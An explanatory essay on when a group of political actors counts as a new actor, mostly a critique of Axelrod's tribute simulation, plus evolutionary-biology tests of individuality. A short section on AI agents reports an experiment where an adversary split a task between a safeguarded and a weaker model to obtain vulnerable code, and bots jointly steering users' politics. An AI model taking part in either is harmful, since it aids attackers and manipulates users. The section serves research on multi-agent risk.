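# How to tell when a group of political actors has become a new actor

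## What does it mean for a group to become an actor?

A higher-level actor is an actor whose parts are, or once were, actors themselves, such as a federation of states, a company of employees, or an empire made up of a core and the neighbours it has subdued. Political scientists, philosophers and biologists have long argued about when such a combination counts as one thing, and computer scientists have joined them now that software agents work in groups. The answer affects how one explains and predicts events. When five villages only trade with one another, an observer has to know what each village wants to predict what will happen next. If the villages have become one actor, the group also has aims of its own, and those may be the only aims the observer needs to know.

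An actor here is a unit whose behaviour can be described as choosing and acting for itself towards others. Philosophers and computer scientists usually say "agent" and mean much the same. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for being an agent: it has beliefs, or at least internal states that represent how things are; it has goals, which represent how it would like things to be; and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. The definition does not mention brains or consciousness, and List applies it to animals, robots and corporations as well as people.

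A higher-level actor's members are the smaller actors inside it. A candidate group is a set of possible members that somebody has picked out to examine before knowing whether it forms an actor.

### Emergence, self-organisation and simulation

Writers on this subject often say that a new actor "emerges". Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call behaviour emergent when a whole made of interacting parts shows it and no part shows it alone. For example, a termite colony builds a mound that a single termite may be unable to build. The paper distinguishes emergence from accumulation, where the total is only more of what the parts were already doing.

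A group is self-organised when its order arises from members following rules about their immediate surroundings, without anyone designing or directing it. Neither emergence nor self-organisation is enough to make a group an actor. When people push towards one door, the resulting jam is emergent, because no one of them could produce it alone, and self-organised, because nobody planned it, but nobody considers it an actor. An actor also does not have to be self-organised. The founders of the United States deliberately designed its central government, which became an actor.

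Much of the work on new actors uses agent-based simulation. The researcher programs a set of units, gives each one a state (such as an amount of wealth) and rules for dealing with the others, and has the computer apply the rules repeatedly. In the purest form, the code doesn't describe groups, so anything that happens at group level results from the units' interactions under those rules. In *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1995) ran ten such units for a thousand simulated years at a time to see whether larger actors would form.

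A simulation can record every payment and every fight, but the researcher still has to decide whether ten actors have turned into two. To find out whether his model had worked, Axelrod first had to write down explicit criteria for a new actor, and he considered this perhaps the most useful outcome of the exercise.

### Five kinds of group

Take a crowd fleeing a fire, a market, a federation, a military alliance and an empire.

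Few people would call the crowd an actor. "The crowd wanted to get out" is shorthand for saying that each person wanted to get out, and once we know that, there is little left to explain. List similarly argues that there is no explanatory benefit in attributing group agency to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment.

A market is a little harder to classify. It is probably not an actor, but this is disputed. Its buyers and sellers jointly settle a price that none of them chose, and newspapers describe it as having moods, but nobody decides on its behalf and it can't make a promise. List denies group agency even to workers on strike and to villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. These people coordinate on purpose, but in his view only the individuals are acting. By that standard, a market is unlikely to qualify. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal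 Foundations of Collective Agency*, are more generous and include a market, an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish among the groups to which one might intuitively attribute collective agency.

Hardly anyone doubts that the American federation became an actor. Its states kept their own governments but gave up the right to make treaties with other nations, and France and Britain recognised the United States as one new country.

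A military alliance looks like an actor during a war. Its members attack and defend together, and an enemy who attacks the weakest of them faces the strength of all. Between wars, each member has its own government, negotiates with whom it likes and may leave. Whether the alliance is an actor depends on which of these facts one counts and how long one observes it. The term "alliance" covers both a pact that dissolves after one campaign and one that has settled its members' wars for two generations. List's remark that joint action can be an ingredient of group agency, but is insufficient on its own, applies here too.

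Empires are hard to classify for a different reason. They clearly act as units, but it is unclear whether the actor is the whole empire or only its core. Axelrod regards the empire, in which a core dominates its neighbours, as the typical way political actors have grown, and he cites Rome, China and Russia's expansion from a small territory around Moscow. But Moscow was an actor before it had an empire, so one could say either that a new actor appeared as the neighbours came under its control or that the old actor acquired more land, money and soldiers. If the provinces obey only because they fear punishment, a skeptic will say that they are complying with the core rather than acting together with it. Many empires will not count as actors if an actor needs a shared purpose, but empires will be among the clearest cases if the test is only control and conduct towards outsiders.

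### Why game theory can't settle it

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Axelrod explained that it doesn't help explain what makes a group an actor, because its models start from a fixed list of players.

A game consists of a set of players *N* = {1, …, *n*}, the options open to each of them, and a payoff *uᵢ* for each player *i* under every combination of choices. The analyst then looks for stable combinations, typically those in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The analyst fixes *N* at the start, and no step of the calculation changes it. If four out of ten states federate, the analyst should now be working with seven players, but nothing in the ten-player game shows that it needs to be rewritten.

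Taking the actors as given does no harm while everyone agrees on who they are. List notes that scholars often modelled the Cold War as a game between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was reasonable for decades, until the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. A few years later, when Yugoslavia had also broken up and the European Common Market was integrating, Axelrod complained that political scientists had many concepts for such changes but no formal model that produced them from within. He added that biologists had likewise taken many-celled organisms for granted, without rigorous theories of how they came about.

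Game theorists' models of coalitions describe how coalitions form but, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, don't settle whether a coalition is one agent. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, at Charles University in Prague, complained more broadly in its founding announcement that plenty of mathematics covers relations between agents on the same level, but nothing comparably good covers the relation between a composite agent and its own parts. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, but it typically leaves out how a group reshapes its members, as a cult does. Jan Kulveit, one of the Prague group's two core researchers, conceded in *Hierarchical Agency* in 2024 that he had no satisfactory answer to what separates a real composite agent from a mere collection of agents.

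### Groups of AI agents

AI agents have revived the question. These are programs that pursue a task by taking their own actions, often with a language model choosing the steps. When many of them interact, the group may acquire goals or capabilities qualitatively different from those of its members, even if each member is harmless. Hammond and colleagues call this emergent agency.

They treat capabilities and goals separately. An emergent capability is something the group can do that no member can do alone. For example, three narrow programs, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals, could together design dangerous new compounds. An emergent goal is an aim that helps predict what the whole group will do, even where it would be unreasonable to ascribe that aim to any one member. For example, moderation bots on a social network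 might together push users' political views in one direction, although their programmers designed each bot only to raise engagement or filter out unwanted posts.

A group can perform much better than its members without becoming a new actor. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and co-workers paired a capable language model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had fewer safeguards. Each model alone succeeded in generating vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, while the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Hammond and colleagues class this as accumulation. That seems right, because an adversary split up the work and sent each piece to whichever model would do it, so the goal was the adversary's throughout.

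In early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and they called the discussion quite speculative. They also said that such phenomena are hard to identify, in theory and in practice. Without a working test, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

### What an actor is, what shows one, and what causes one

Three questions about higher-level actors are easily confused: what one is, what observable signs show that one exists, and what causes one to form. Axelrod's paper offers a list of criteria for identifying a new actor and a mechanism, extortion under threat of war, by which one might form. The two can be judged separately, since the criteria could be sound even if no real state ever formed by extortion.

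*Corporate Actors*, a 1990 paper by Flam, examines what causes a corporate actor to form, as the members of an organisation transfer decision-making rights and control upwards. Such a transfer isn't a reliable sign that a new actor exists, even once the founding treaty takes effect. Governments sometimes sign founding treaties and then ignore them, so a plausible cause can be present without a new actor forming.

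Philosophers disagree about what an actor is. Daniel Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is an agent, and that there is no further fact to discover. For List, being an agent consists in meeting his three conditions, and successful prediction is good evidence that a thing meets them.

Tests rely on signs that a group is an actor, so one can often apply them without settling this dispute. But the dispute affects what passing a test shows. One test is whether outsiders treat the group as one party. If such treatment is only a sign, outsiders can be wrong, and neighbours may mistake a group of feuding warlords for a single actor for years. That mistake is impossible if being an actor consists in such treatment.

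### What makes a test good

A test for whether a group has become an actor is useful only if a group can fail it, and a loose enough description fits anything. Jørgensen and colleagues consider an analyst who credits a group with a goal that every possible outcome satisfies equally well. Whatever the group does then counts as the best means to its goal, so the group passes as a rational agent. A pile of gravel would pass too, because the description predicts nothing. They therefore also require that the candidate's way of choosing change in response to at least some change in the rest of the system. Simulations carry a further risk, since a model's rules may guarantee the behaviour that the researcher means to test for.

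A test should also give few false positives, so it should be tried on groups that are probably not actors. Crowds and markets are useful cases because both look coordinated from a distance. Seen from above, people running from a fire resemble a school of fish avoiding a predator, and Jørgensen and colleagues name the school of fish as a group that one might well credit with collective agency. If the two cases differ, the difference must lie in what the members respond to. A person alone in the building would still run for the door, whereas a fish in a school turns partly in response to its neighbours. The distinction is less clear in real crowds, since frightened people also follow one another. But a test that registers only similar movement at the same moment will count any crowd fleeing a fire as an actor, so it needs some way to separate a common response to an outside event from dependence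 among the members. Markets are a harder case. Counting a market as an actor is a mistake on List's account but perhaps not on that of Jørgensen and colleagues, so anyone proposing a test should justify how it classifies markets.

Finally, anyone who proposes a test should say whether its condition is necessary, so that a group that fails it is not an actor, or sufficient, so that a group that meets it is one. Anyone who denies that wartime alliances are actors can't treat fighting side by side as sufficient, though it might still be necessary for some kinds of political actor. Other conditions come in degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues, for instance, measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent.

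The choice between strict requirements and matters of degree is most important where a condition sounds absolute. Axelrod looks for little rebellion among the members, and he notes that the United States had only low levels of it, at least until the Civil War. If the absence of rebellion were a strict requirement, the United States would have stopped being an actor in 1861, even though its army was fighting a war. Treating rebellion as a matter of degree avoids this conclusion but requires deciding how much rebellion an actor can have.

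## Which tests did Axelrod propose, and did his simulated groups pass them?

Axelrod proposed three tests for a new political actor: effective control over its members, collective action, and recognition by others. He took them mainly from international law and from how existing states have recognised new ones. He gives the example of the thirteen American colonies, which by these tests became one nation when they established a central government.

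| Test | What to look for | The thirteen colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Little rebellion | Low levels of it, at least until the Civil War |
| | No foreign policy pursued by members on their own | A ban on treaties between single states and other nations |
| Collective action | The strong protect the weak | Federal interests prevailed over state interests in some important domains |
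| | Members act together towards outsiders | A common policy on war and peace |
| Recognition | Outsiders treat the group as one actor | France, Britain and others recognised its independence |

The American column differs from the general test only in its criterion for collective action. The general test requires the strong to protect the weak, but for the colonies Axelrod instead cites central control over important resources, which let federal interests prevail over those of the states. Neither condition guarantees the other, since a government can override its members without protecting them, and allies can protect one another without a central government.

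A group can pass one of the two sub-tests about foreign policy and fail the other. Wartime allies pass the second and fail the first, while a conquered province may have no foreign policy of its own and still contribute nothing to its conqueror's wars. The evidence also differs between real and simulated cases, because a simulation has no written ban on separate treaties and the researcher has to infer control from what the members do.

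In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), which reprints the paper, Axelrod writes that the colonies had fascinated him since college as independent actors who gave up some autonomy to work together better. His model instead follows the case he considered more typical, the growth of empires, and is based on extortion. He cited Charles Tilly's historical work on the role of coercion in making states.

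### The rules of the tribute model

Ten actors sit in a circle, so each has two neighbours. Each starts with a random amount of wealth between 300 and 500. Wealth is the only resource and doubles as military strength. Every simulated year, the program picks three actors at random, one after another, and each may demand tribute from another. Whoever receives a demand either pays or fights. At the end of the year, every actor collects a harvest of 20.

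A target that pays hands over 250, or all its wealth if it has less. If it fights, each side loses an amount equal to 25 per cent of the other side's wealth, or proportionally less if one side is too poor to lose that much. The weaker side loses more. For example, when an actor with 400 fights one with 300, the stronger falls to 325 and the weaker to 200. Actors can't conquer territory, because Axelrod wanted all ten to survive as separate units, so that any larger actor would be a combination of them.

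An active actor chooses its target by a score. If *A* is the demander's wealth and *T* the target's, the score is

(*A* − *T*) / *A* × min(250, *T*).

A demander weighs each possible target's vulnerability and how much that target could pay. A good target is weak enough to give in but rich enough to be worth threatening. For a demander with wealth of 900, the ideal target has 250. A demander makes no demand if no possible target is weaker than itself.

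The target fights if and only if fighting would cost it less than paying. Suppose a demander with wealth of 900 threatens a target with 400. Fighting would cost the target 225, a quarter of the demander's wealth, and paying would cost 250, so the target fights. If the demander had more than 1,000, fighting would cost more than 250 and the target would pay. At the start no actor has more than 500, so a fight costs a target at most 125, and the earliest demands lead to war.

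Groups can form because actors develop commitments. A commitment is the percentage of its strength that one actor lends another in a fight. All commitments between actors start at zero. The commitment between two actors rises by 10 percentage points when one pays tribute to the other or when they fight on the same side, and it falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides. It can't go below 0 or above 100, and it is always mutual. Axelrod reasons that tribute increases commitment because the payer comes partly under the receiver's domination and the receiver wants to protect a source of income.

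When two actors fight, an adjacent actor joins whichever side it is more committed to, and stays neutral if it is equally committed to both. Suppose the demander with 900 in the earlier example has an ally with 1,000, which is 20 per cent committed to it and not at all committed to the target. The ally lends 200, so the attacking side has 1,100 and fighting would now cost the target 275. The target therefore pays, and the ally loses nothing. The payment creates a commitment of 10 per cent between the demander and the target, so the target may support the demander's next demand.

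Axelrod wanted the model to resemble land warfare, so allies have to form an unbroken chain. Actor 5 can make a demand of actor 8 only if 6 and 7 both side with 5, and actor 10 can help defend 8 only if 9 does too. Allies share the damage in proportion to the strength each contributed. Everyone knows everyone else's wealth and commitments, so the actor making a demand and its target can both work out in advance who would join a fight and how much they would lose.

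### Five simulated histories

Axelrod reports five populations, each run for 1,000 years under the same rules. The opening years of population 1 show how an alliance starts. In year 9, actor 5 demanded tribute from its neighbour, actor 4, which fought and suffered greater losses than 5. A year later actor 5 repeated the demand, and 4, now poorer, paid. In year 11, with 4's support, actor 5 got tribute from 3. In year 14, actor 5 made a demand of 2, which refused, and 3 and 4, which had both paid tribute to 5, fought alongside it against 2.

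The histories then diverged. Population 1 had three rich actors, population 2 had four, and population 3 had two. Population 2 had no fights after year 200, while fighting in population 3 came and went. Starting wealth did not predict success. Of the fifty actors in all five runs, fourteen finished with over 10,000, and half of those had started with less than average.

Axelrod identified candidate groups by looking for clusters, which are sets of actors all committed to one another at 50 per cent or more. Tables in *The Complexity of Cooperation* show population 2 in years 25 and 50. In year 25, most commitments were weak and between near neighbours, and only the pair of 8 and 9 had reached 50 per cent. By year 50, the population had split into a cluster of six (8, 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3, which are adjacent because the actors are arranged in a circle) and a cluster of four (4 to 7). Of the 21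 pairs within the two clusters, 17 were committed at 100 per cent. No actor had any commitment to an actor in the other cluster.

Actors 4 and 5 ended up in the same cluster after alternating between cooperation and conflict. In year 32, actor 5 helped defend 4 against 3, and later that year 4 attacked 5 with 3's help. Actor 5 attacked 4 in year 35, defended it again in year 36 and took tribute from it in year 42. From year 46 they fought side by side in wars that involved all ten actors. A war of that size adds 10 points to every pair on the same side, up to the maximum, and removes 10 from every pair on opposite sides, so each one deepens an existing division.

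In population 1, wars of this kind ruined the strongest actor. In year 911, actor 10 made a demand of actor 9, and actors 5 to 9 ended up fighting all the others. Actor 5, the richest, was only 10 per cent committed to actor 9, but it had no commitment to actor 10, so it joined with a tenth of its strength and lost little. Later that year actor 9 attacked actor 10, and actor 5 contributed a fifth. The same sides fought five more wars between 915 and 918, with larger forces as commitments rose. The wealth of actor 5 fell sharply, as did that of actors 2 and 4, the richest on the other side. The fighting destroyed more than three-quarters of the population's total wealth, the only collapse on this scale in the five runs. Axelrod compares this with "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for strong powers' excessive commitments.

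Within a cluster, the strongest member usually stayed strong by demanding tribute from the weaker ones. It picked the most lucrative target each time, so its demands tended to rotate, which stopped any one victim from growing. Sometimes a member escaped demands long enough to start collecting tribute from still weaker ones. In population 3, actor 5 grew rich this way beside actor 7, the strongest in its cluster.

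### Axelrod's verdict

When Axelrod applied his tests to the clusters, he found no rebellion, since no member fought the strongest member of its cluster. Secondary members sometimes fought one another while the strongest stayed out. Independent foreign policy was rare, and occurred when a commitment to a weak client drew the strongest member into trouble. Strong members protected weak ones, and members acted together towards outsiders in attack and defence.

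Axelrod reasoned that the clusters passed the test of recognition because outsiders foresaw their joint action and took it into account. Since the clusters were stable, he treated these short-term calculations as equivalent to long-term recognition. He concluded that the clusters had all the attributes of a new political actor to a high degree, and that even the exceptions were of a kind found in real international affairs.

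That remark about exceptions doesn't help Axelrod's case much. Great powers do get dragged into their clients' wars, as in the model. But a great power and its client are normally two actors, so this resemblance is no reason to count them as one.

### Could a cluster have rebelled?

Axelrod says he didn't build the absence of rebellion into the model, since several members of a cluster could have joined in attacking the strongest. A result that the rules guarantee is no evidence that a new actor has emerged. Axelrod is right in the sense that no rule mentions rebellion, but the rules for making and answering demands exclude the revolt he describes as soon as the strongest member's wealth reaches 1,000.

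Let *S* be the wealth of the strongest member, *D* the combined strength of everyone who would defend it (including itself), and *R* the combined strength of the rebels. The rebels make a demand only if *R* > *D*. If the strongest member fights, the rebels do *R*/4 damage, of which it bears (*S*/*D*) × *R*/4. Because *R* is greater than *D*, this share is greater than *S*/4. If *S* is at least 1,000, the strongest member would lose more than 250 by fighting, so it pays tribute instead. A successful revolt would therefore appear as a payment to the rebels, which Axelrod's test wouldn't detect because it checked whether fights occurred.

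A member can also rebel by refusing to pay tribute. Suppose the strongest member of a cluster has 2,000 and demands tribute from a member with 400. Alone, the target would lose everything by fighting, so it pays 250. If a neighbour lends it 800, the defending side has 1,200, and the target bears a third of the 500 in damage, or about 167. That is less than the 250 it would pay in tribute, so it refuses, and a fight against the strongest member follows.

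This requires the neighbour to be more committed to the target than to the strongest member. Such neighbours can exist while a cluster is forming. Once every commitment inside the cluster has reached 100 per cent, every bystander is equally committed to both parties and stays neutral, so a poor member faces the strongest alone and pays. Tribute also works against rebellion, because each payment raises the payer's commitment to the strongest member, up to the maximum. The finding of no rebellion is therefore some evidence about young clusters, where a member could have refused to pay, but very little about mature ones with a rich leader.

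The same arithmetic explains the civil wars. If a secondary member with a wealth of 600 demands payment from another with 300, fighting costs the target 150 and paying costs it 250, so the target fights. The strongest member keeps the others poor enough to fight one another, and is too rich for any of them to fight alone.

Axelrod treats civil wars as compatible with effective control because the strongest member tolerated them. This is a generous standard. If the American government had stood aside while Ohio fought Pennsylvania, few people would have said it effectively controlled either state. "Tolerated" also implies a choice that the strongest member may not have in the model. It could usually stop such a fight by taking sides, but the rules keep it neutral if it is fully committed to both parties. A cluster therefore becomes less able to keep the peace among its members as their commitments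 to each other grow.

The paper doesn't explain how Axelrod searched for rebellions. The program, *Tribute40.p* on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, can flag a "potential rebellion", but only when an actor attacks a richer one to which it is committed at 100 per cent. It doesn't flag refusals, or attacks between members committed at 50 to 90 per cent, who still belong to the same cluster by his definition. This report is switched off in the archived copy, but the published runs may have used other settings, since users set up a run by editing constants at the top of the program, as Axelrod (1996) explains in *Tribute README*.

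### Protection and joint action

Protection and joint action follow almost directly from how Axelrod picked his candidates. All members of a cluster are committed to one another at 50 per cent or more. Under the joining rule, an actor always joins a fight if it is committed to one party and not to the other. So if an outsider attacks a member and nobody in the cluster is committed to the outsider, each of the other members joins the defence with at least half its strength, as long as the chain of allies is unbroken. The rule applies equally to weak members, so the strong protect them too.

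In population 2, commitments between the two clusters had fallen to zero by year 50. The table of commitments for that year was enough to predict that members of each cluster would fight together against the other, so the fact that they did adds no evidence that either cluster had become one actor.

The model does, however, produce clusters that its rules don't specify. No rule assigns actors 4 to 7 to one group and the rest to another. That division arose from a particular sequence of threats and wars, and different sequences produced different histories. Axelrod presents the model as an existence proof that simple local rules can generate a higher level of organisation. It at least proves that rules about pairs of actors can divide a population into tightly bound blocs.

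Tribute may not be necessary even for clusters to form. In one variation, Axelrod removed wealth from everyone's calculations and had every target fight. Two clear clusters still formed, one of them with virtually all the wealth. Nobody paid tribute in that version, so repeated fights and the commitment rule were enough to produce the clusters.

It is more doubtful that the clusters prevent their members from having independent foreign policies. No part of the model makes decisions for a cluster. Whichever member is active picks a target by its own calculation, the rest join automatically, and no member can veto the fight. Independent policy will be rare if it means one member fighting while its partners stay out, because the joining rule gives the partners little choice. But the tests for control and collective action then depend on the same automatic joining, so passing both is little more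 evidence than passing one. If independent policy instead means members deciding for themselves whom to threaten and when to resist, it includes nearly everything a cluster does abroad.

An example shows how this differs from choosing as a group. Suppose an outsider with 1,200 demands tribute from a member with 400. Alone, the member would lose 300 by fighting, so it would pay 250. Now suppose it has an ally in its own cluster with 1,000, committed at 50 per cent, who lends 500. The damage is still 300, but the ally bears 167 of it and the member only 133, so the member fights. Together they lose 300 to avoid paying 250, whereas a cluster that applied the same rule to its total losses would have paid. A comment in the source code on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site confirms that the target's calculation leaves out the damage to its helpers.

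Axelrod recognises the problem and writes that actors decide on the basis of their own calculations, so even a weak one can drag a strong one into a struggle. He counts this as a rare exception to control, but members make every decision by their own calculations. The rules also make weak actors the likely source of trouble. An actor with wealth of 1,000 or more always pays when it is the target, by the same calculation that applies to the strongest member of a cluster. The target in every war therefore has less than 1,000, and a richer actor enters a war only by making the demand itself or coming to another actor's aid.

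When the wars from year 911 began, actors 5 and 9 were committed to each other at 10 per cent, so by the 50 per cent definition they didn't yet belong to the same cluster. If each war added 10 points and nothing else intervened, they reached the threshold only after the fourth. The wars are therefore better evidence that a rich actor can be absorbed into a bloc by fighting for it than that an established cluster can control its members' foreign policy. They also suggest that loyalties in population 1 were still unsettled after nine centuries.

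### Recognition

For recognition, Axelrod relies on his stated assumption that everyone can anticipate the effect of current alliances. A demander counts the strength of every actor that would defend the target. No outsider can overlook an alliance or mistake a loose one for a firm one, so a cluster can't fail the recognition test.

Outsiders, moreover, take into account a sum of individual contributions, which they calculate the same way for a cluster bound together at 100 per cent as for a few actors whose 10 per cent commitments happen to bring them into one war. They never deal with the cluster as a unit. Each demand goes to a single actor, which decides for itself whether to fight or pay out of its own wealth. France recognised the United States as a country, which is different from estimating how many of the thirteen states would join a battle.

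Axelrod's evidence that outsiders recognised the clusters as actors is that the clusters lasted. This offers some support, because an outsider that plans for the same bloc year after year behaves much as if it recognised one actor. But he gives no figures for how long clusters lasted or how often their membership changed, and a durable alliance of separate states would pass this test just as easily. He also notes that in international politics commitments are harder to predict than wealth. If the simulated actors had to infer commitments from past behaviour, outsiders could be wrong about who would join, and a cluster could then fail the recognition test.

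### Tribute and divided membership

Tribute inside a cluster resembles taxation, since the strongest member collects from the others and commits much of its wealth to their defence when an outsider attacks. But the demand is still "pay or else", because the rule for choosing a target doesn't distinguish members from outsiders. An actor may threaten war on a neighbour to which it is fully committed, if that neighbour offers the best score.

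Axelrod's measure of commitment doesn't distinguish extortion from alliance. Five payments of tribute raise the commitment between two actors from zero to 50 per cent, which is enough to make them a cluster even if they have never fought on the same side. Because each act of compliance counts as loyalty, the measure won't convince someone who doubts that an empire is a single actor.

Another difficulty is that clusters can share members. Population 2 divided neatly, but Axelrod says in a note that in many cases one or two actors belonged to both of two large clusters. If a shared actor is fully committed to everyone in both, it stays neutral when they fight each other, so neither cluster can count on it. Because allies must form an unbroken chain, its neutrality also stops other members from reaching targets on its far side. With one shared actor at each of the two borders on the circle,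 the clusters could fight only over the shared actors. An observer might mistake this result of geography and divided loyalty for a settled peace between two new actors.

Some kinds of group can share members and still each be an actor. A person can belong to a company and a church, for example, and both may act. But Axelrod borrowed his tests from the recognition of states, and two governments that claim the same province don't usually both have effective control over it. In his verdict, Axelrod doesn't mention the shared members or say which cluster, if either, controlled them.

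### No pass marks and no comparison

Axelrod asks for "little" rebellion and finds that independent policy was "rare", but gives no number for how much of either would count as failure. He also doesn't publish the number of civil wars, or the share of attacks on outsiders in which all members took part. His only numerical threshold is the 50 per cent commitment that defines a cluster, which he introduces just as an example of high commitment. Changing this threshold can change which groups are candidates. At 70 per cent, the cluster of four in year 50 of population 2 no longer qualifies, because actors 4 and 6 are committed to each other at only 60 per cent. It becomes two overlapping sets of three, one without 4 and one without 6.

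Axelrod also did not use a null model, meaning a comparison case without the suspected group structure, so it is hard to tell whether that structure causes the peace inside a cluster. In population 2, nobody rebelled after year 200, but nobody fought anyone else either. No actor with wealth of 1,000 or more, inside a cluster or outside one, ever fights in answer to a demand. Comparing members with non-members would have shown this.

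The variations come closest to filling the gap, but Axelrod reports their effects on wealth, wars and commitments without applying the three tests to them. In one variation, every actor could reach every other, as if by sea, and a single powerful actor tended to dominate, with relatively dense commitments. It would be useful to know whether such a world contains one new actor or none. If the cluster included all ten actors, there would be no outsiders to recognise it or for its members to act jointly towards.

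Five runs are enough for an existence proof, but few for judging how clusters usually behave. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod says he doesn't claim that the model is realistic or very general. *Appearances can be deceiving* re-implemented another of his simulations, on the evolution of norms, and got the opposite results by running it for longer, changing some parameters slightly or altering arbitrary assumptions. That study didn't examine the tribute model, whose clusters may be more robust.

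The finding about rebellion, however, depends on one such assumption. Axelrod fixed the largest demand at 250 so that actors would not have to calculate what to ask for, and he calls the choice arbitrary. An actor with wealth of 10,000 loses far less by paying 250 than by fighting a war. If rebels with a combined wealth of 11,000 could demand 40 per cent of its wealth when it had no allies, it would lose 4,000 by paying and 2,750 by fighting, so it would fight and the cluster would have a rebellion.

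## How can we tell that members have lost their autonomy?

Axelrod judged a group's control over its members by whether they refrained from rebelling and from running their own foreign policy. A member may refrain because it lacks the means to act alone, because a rule prohibits it from doing so, or because it doesn't want to, even though it is able and allowed to. In the last case, the member may have as much autonomy as ever, since autonomy is how far its actions depend on its own state and choices rather than on the group's.

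### Cannot, may not and does not

Suppose three provinces of a kingdom have gone fifty years without signing a treaty with a foreign power. The northern province has no diplomats, army or money, so it has nothing to offer a foreign government. The coastal province has all three, but the king has banned it from making treaties and would send troops to enforce the ban. The mountain province also has all three and is allowed to make treaties, but it gets on well with its neighbours and has never needed one.

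The three provinces have identical records, but they would probably behave differently if the monarchy collapsed. The coastal province might sign a treaty within weeks, the northern one would have to look for a new protector, and the mountain one would carry on as before. An observer therefore needs more than the record to tell them apart.

| Observation | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
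| A long record without separate action | The member does not act alone | Whether it could, and whether anyone would stop it |
| A law or treaty against separate action | The member may not act alone | Whether anyone enforces the ban |
| An attempt that the group blocks or punishes | The ban has force | Whether a stronger member would have succeeded |
| No army, treasury or diplomats of its own | The member cannot act alone at present | Whether it could rebuild them |
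| Collapse after separation from the group | The member cannot survive alone | Whether another group would have served it as well |

A ban on members acting separately is weak evidence that they can't. The US Constitution banned states from making their own treaties and alliances, but eleven states formed a confederacy in 1861, raised armies and sent envoys to Europe. They could do this because they had kept their own governments, taxes and militias.

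### The evolutionary test

Evolutionary biologists use a stricter test, based on what the members can do. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed it in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), a book about events such as the origin of many-celled animals. *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke 2014) quotes their definition, in which units that could replicate independently before a transition can replicate only as part of a larger whole after it. For example, mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer reproduce outside the cell.

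*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions, and a group must meet both to become a new individual. Its members must depend on one another, so that they couldn't replicate if the group broke up. There must also be so little conflict inside the group that a biologist can treat it as a single organism maximising its own fitness, which is roughly its success in leaving descendants.

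Some species meet only one of the two conditions. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but their queens can still breed without soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on their colonies, but between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which wastes the colony's resources. West and colleagues count neither as a completed transition. Similarly, members who can't leave a political group may still fight over who runs it.

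Honeybees show how a ban can become an inability. Workers destroy each other's eggs so efficiently that natural selection favours workers that don't try to reproduce. This policing also affects whether workers develop ovaries at all. Something similar could happen to a state that gives up its army under pressure from a protector and, two generations later, has nobody left who knows how to command one. An observer would first see a ban, then voluntary compliance, and finally an inability to do otherwise.

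Mutual dependence has to be judged relative to a particular group. As West and colleagues point out, a male lion depends on zebras for food and a lioness to mate with, but that is separate from whether the lion's cells depend on one another. A political test needs the same restriction. A small country that needs imports to feed itself depends on the world market, but that does not make it part of any one of its suppliers.

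### Have human societies made the transition?

West and colleagues answer no on both conditions. Others disagree, and the journal *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* devoted an issue to the dispute in 2023. Its introduction, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), describes a wide range of positions. According to one contribution, a higher-level unit emerged more than half a million years ago, when bands joined into tribes with distinct cultures. Others describe the agricultural revolution as a transition, and another anticipates a future symbiosis between people and artificial intelligence. The proposed dates differ so much that the researchers probably aren't all testing for the same thing.

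In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) makes the most direct attempt to track members' loss of independence. He followed the largest political unit of each period over 12,000 years and recorded its population, number of occupations and "inseparability", meaning the inability of individuals or small subgroups to survive and reproduce apart from any society. Palaeolithic societies had perhaps two to four roles. The first Mesopotamian city-states, almost 6,000 years ago, had more than ten occupations, the Roman Empire had several hundred, and a current American list has 5,412. Carmel concludes that inseparability has been nearly complete since the first cities, because no small group that left would have all the skills it needed.

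The figures for occupations are much better evidence than the claim about inseparability. Carmel concedes that inseparability can't be quantified because there are no data on early separations, so he infers it largely from specialisation. He also doesn't count the ancient Greek colonies around the Mediterranean as separations, because they kept up relations with their parent cities. But the colonists may have been able to cut those ties even though they didn't. He does count the Polynesians who settled Easter Island in the twelfth or thirteenth century and formed an independent society.

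Even if Carmel is right that modern people can't live outside society, that doesn't tell us which society they belong to. An accountant who moves from Lyon to Montreal still needs farmers, doctors and electricians, but no longer needs French ones, whereas a liver cell can't move to another body in this way. Carmel's measure therefore supports the claim that individuals depend on some complex society, but gives little reason to think that France, the European Union or any other candidate group has become the higher-level actor.

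McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, makes a related objection. A set of people must be a distinct entity before it can become an individual, and he thinks most human groups are only weakly distinct because their memberships cut across one another. A person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a county school board, with different people in each, whereas organelles sit inside cells, and cells inside organs.

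McShea also argues that human specialisation is mostly reversible. A fireman occasionally becomes a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. People could survive alone in the wild, at least physiologically, while as far as anyone knows our cells could not. McShea admits that much of his evidence is impressionistic, and he claims only to raise doubts. The issue's editors placed his article last to stress how speculative the field still is.

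The later dispute is about whether societies reproduce. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, accepts that people have become more dependent on one another but denies that this makes a society an evolutionary individual. For natural selection to act on societies in the way that led to animals, societies would have to produce daughter societies that inherit their traits, but they rarely do this and mostly grow or persist instead.

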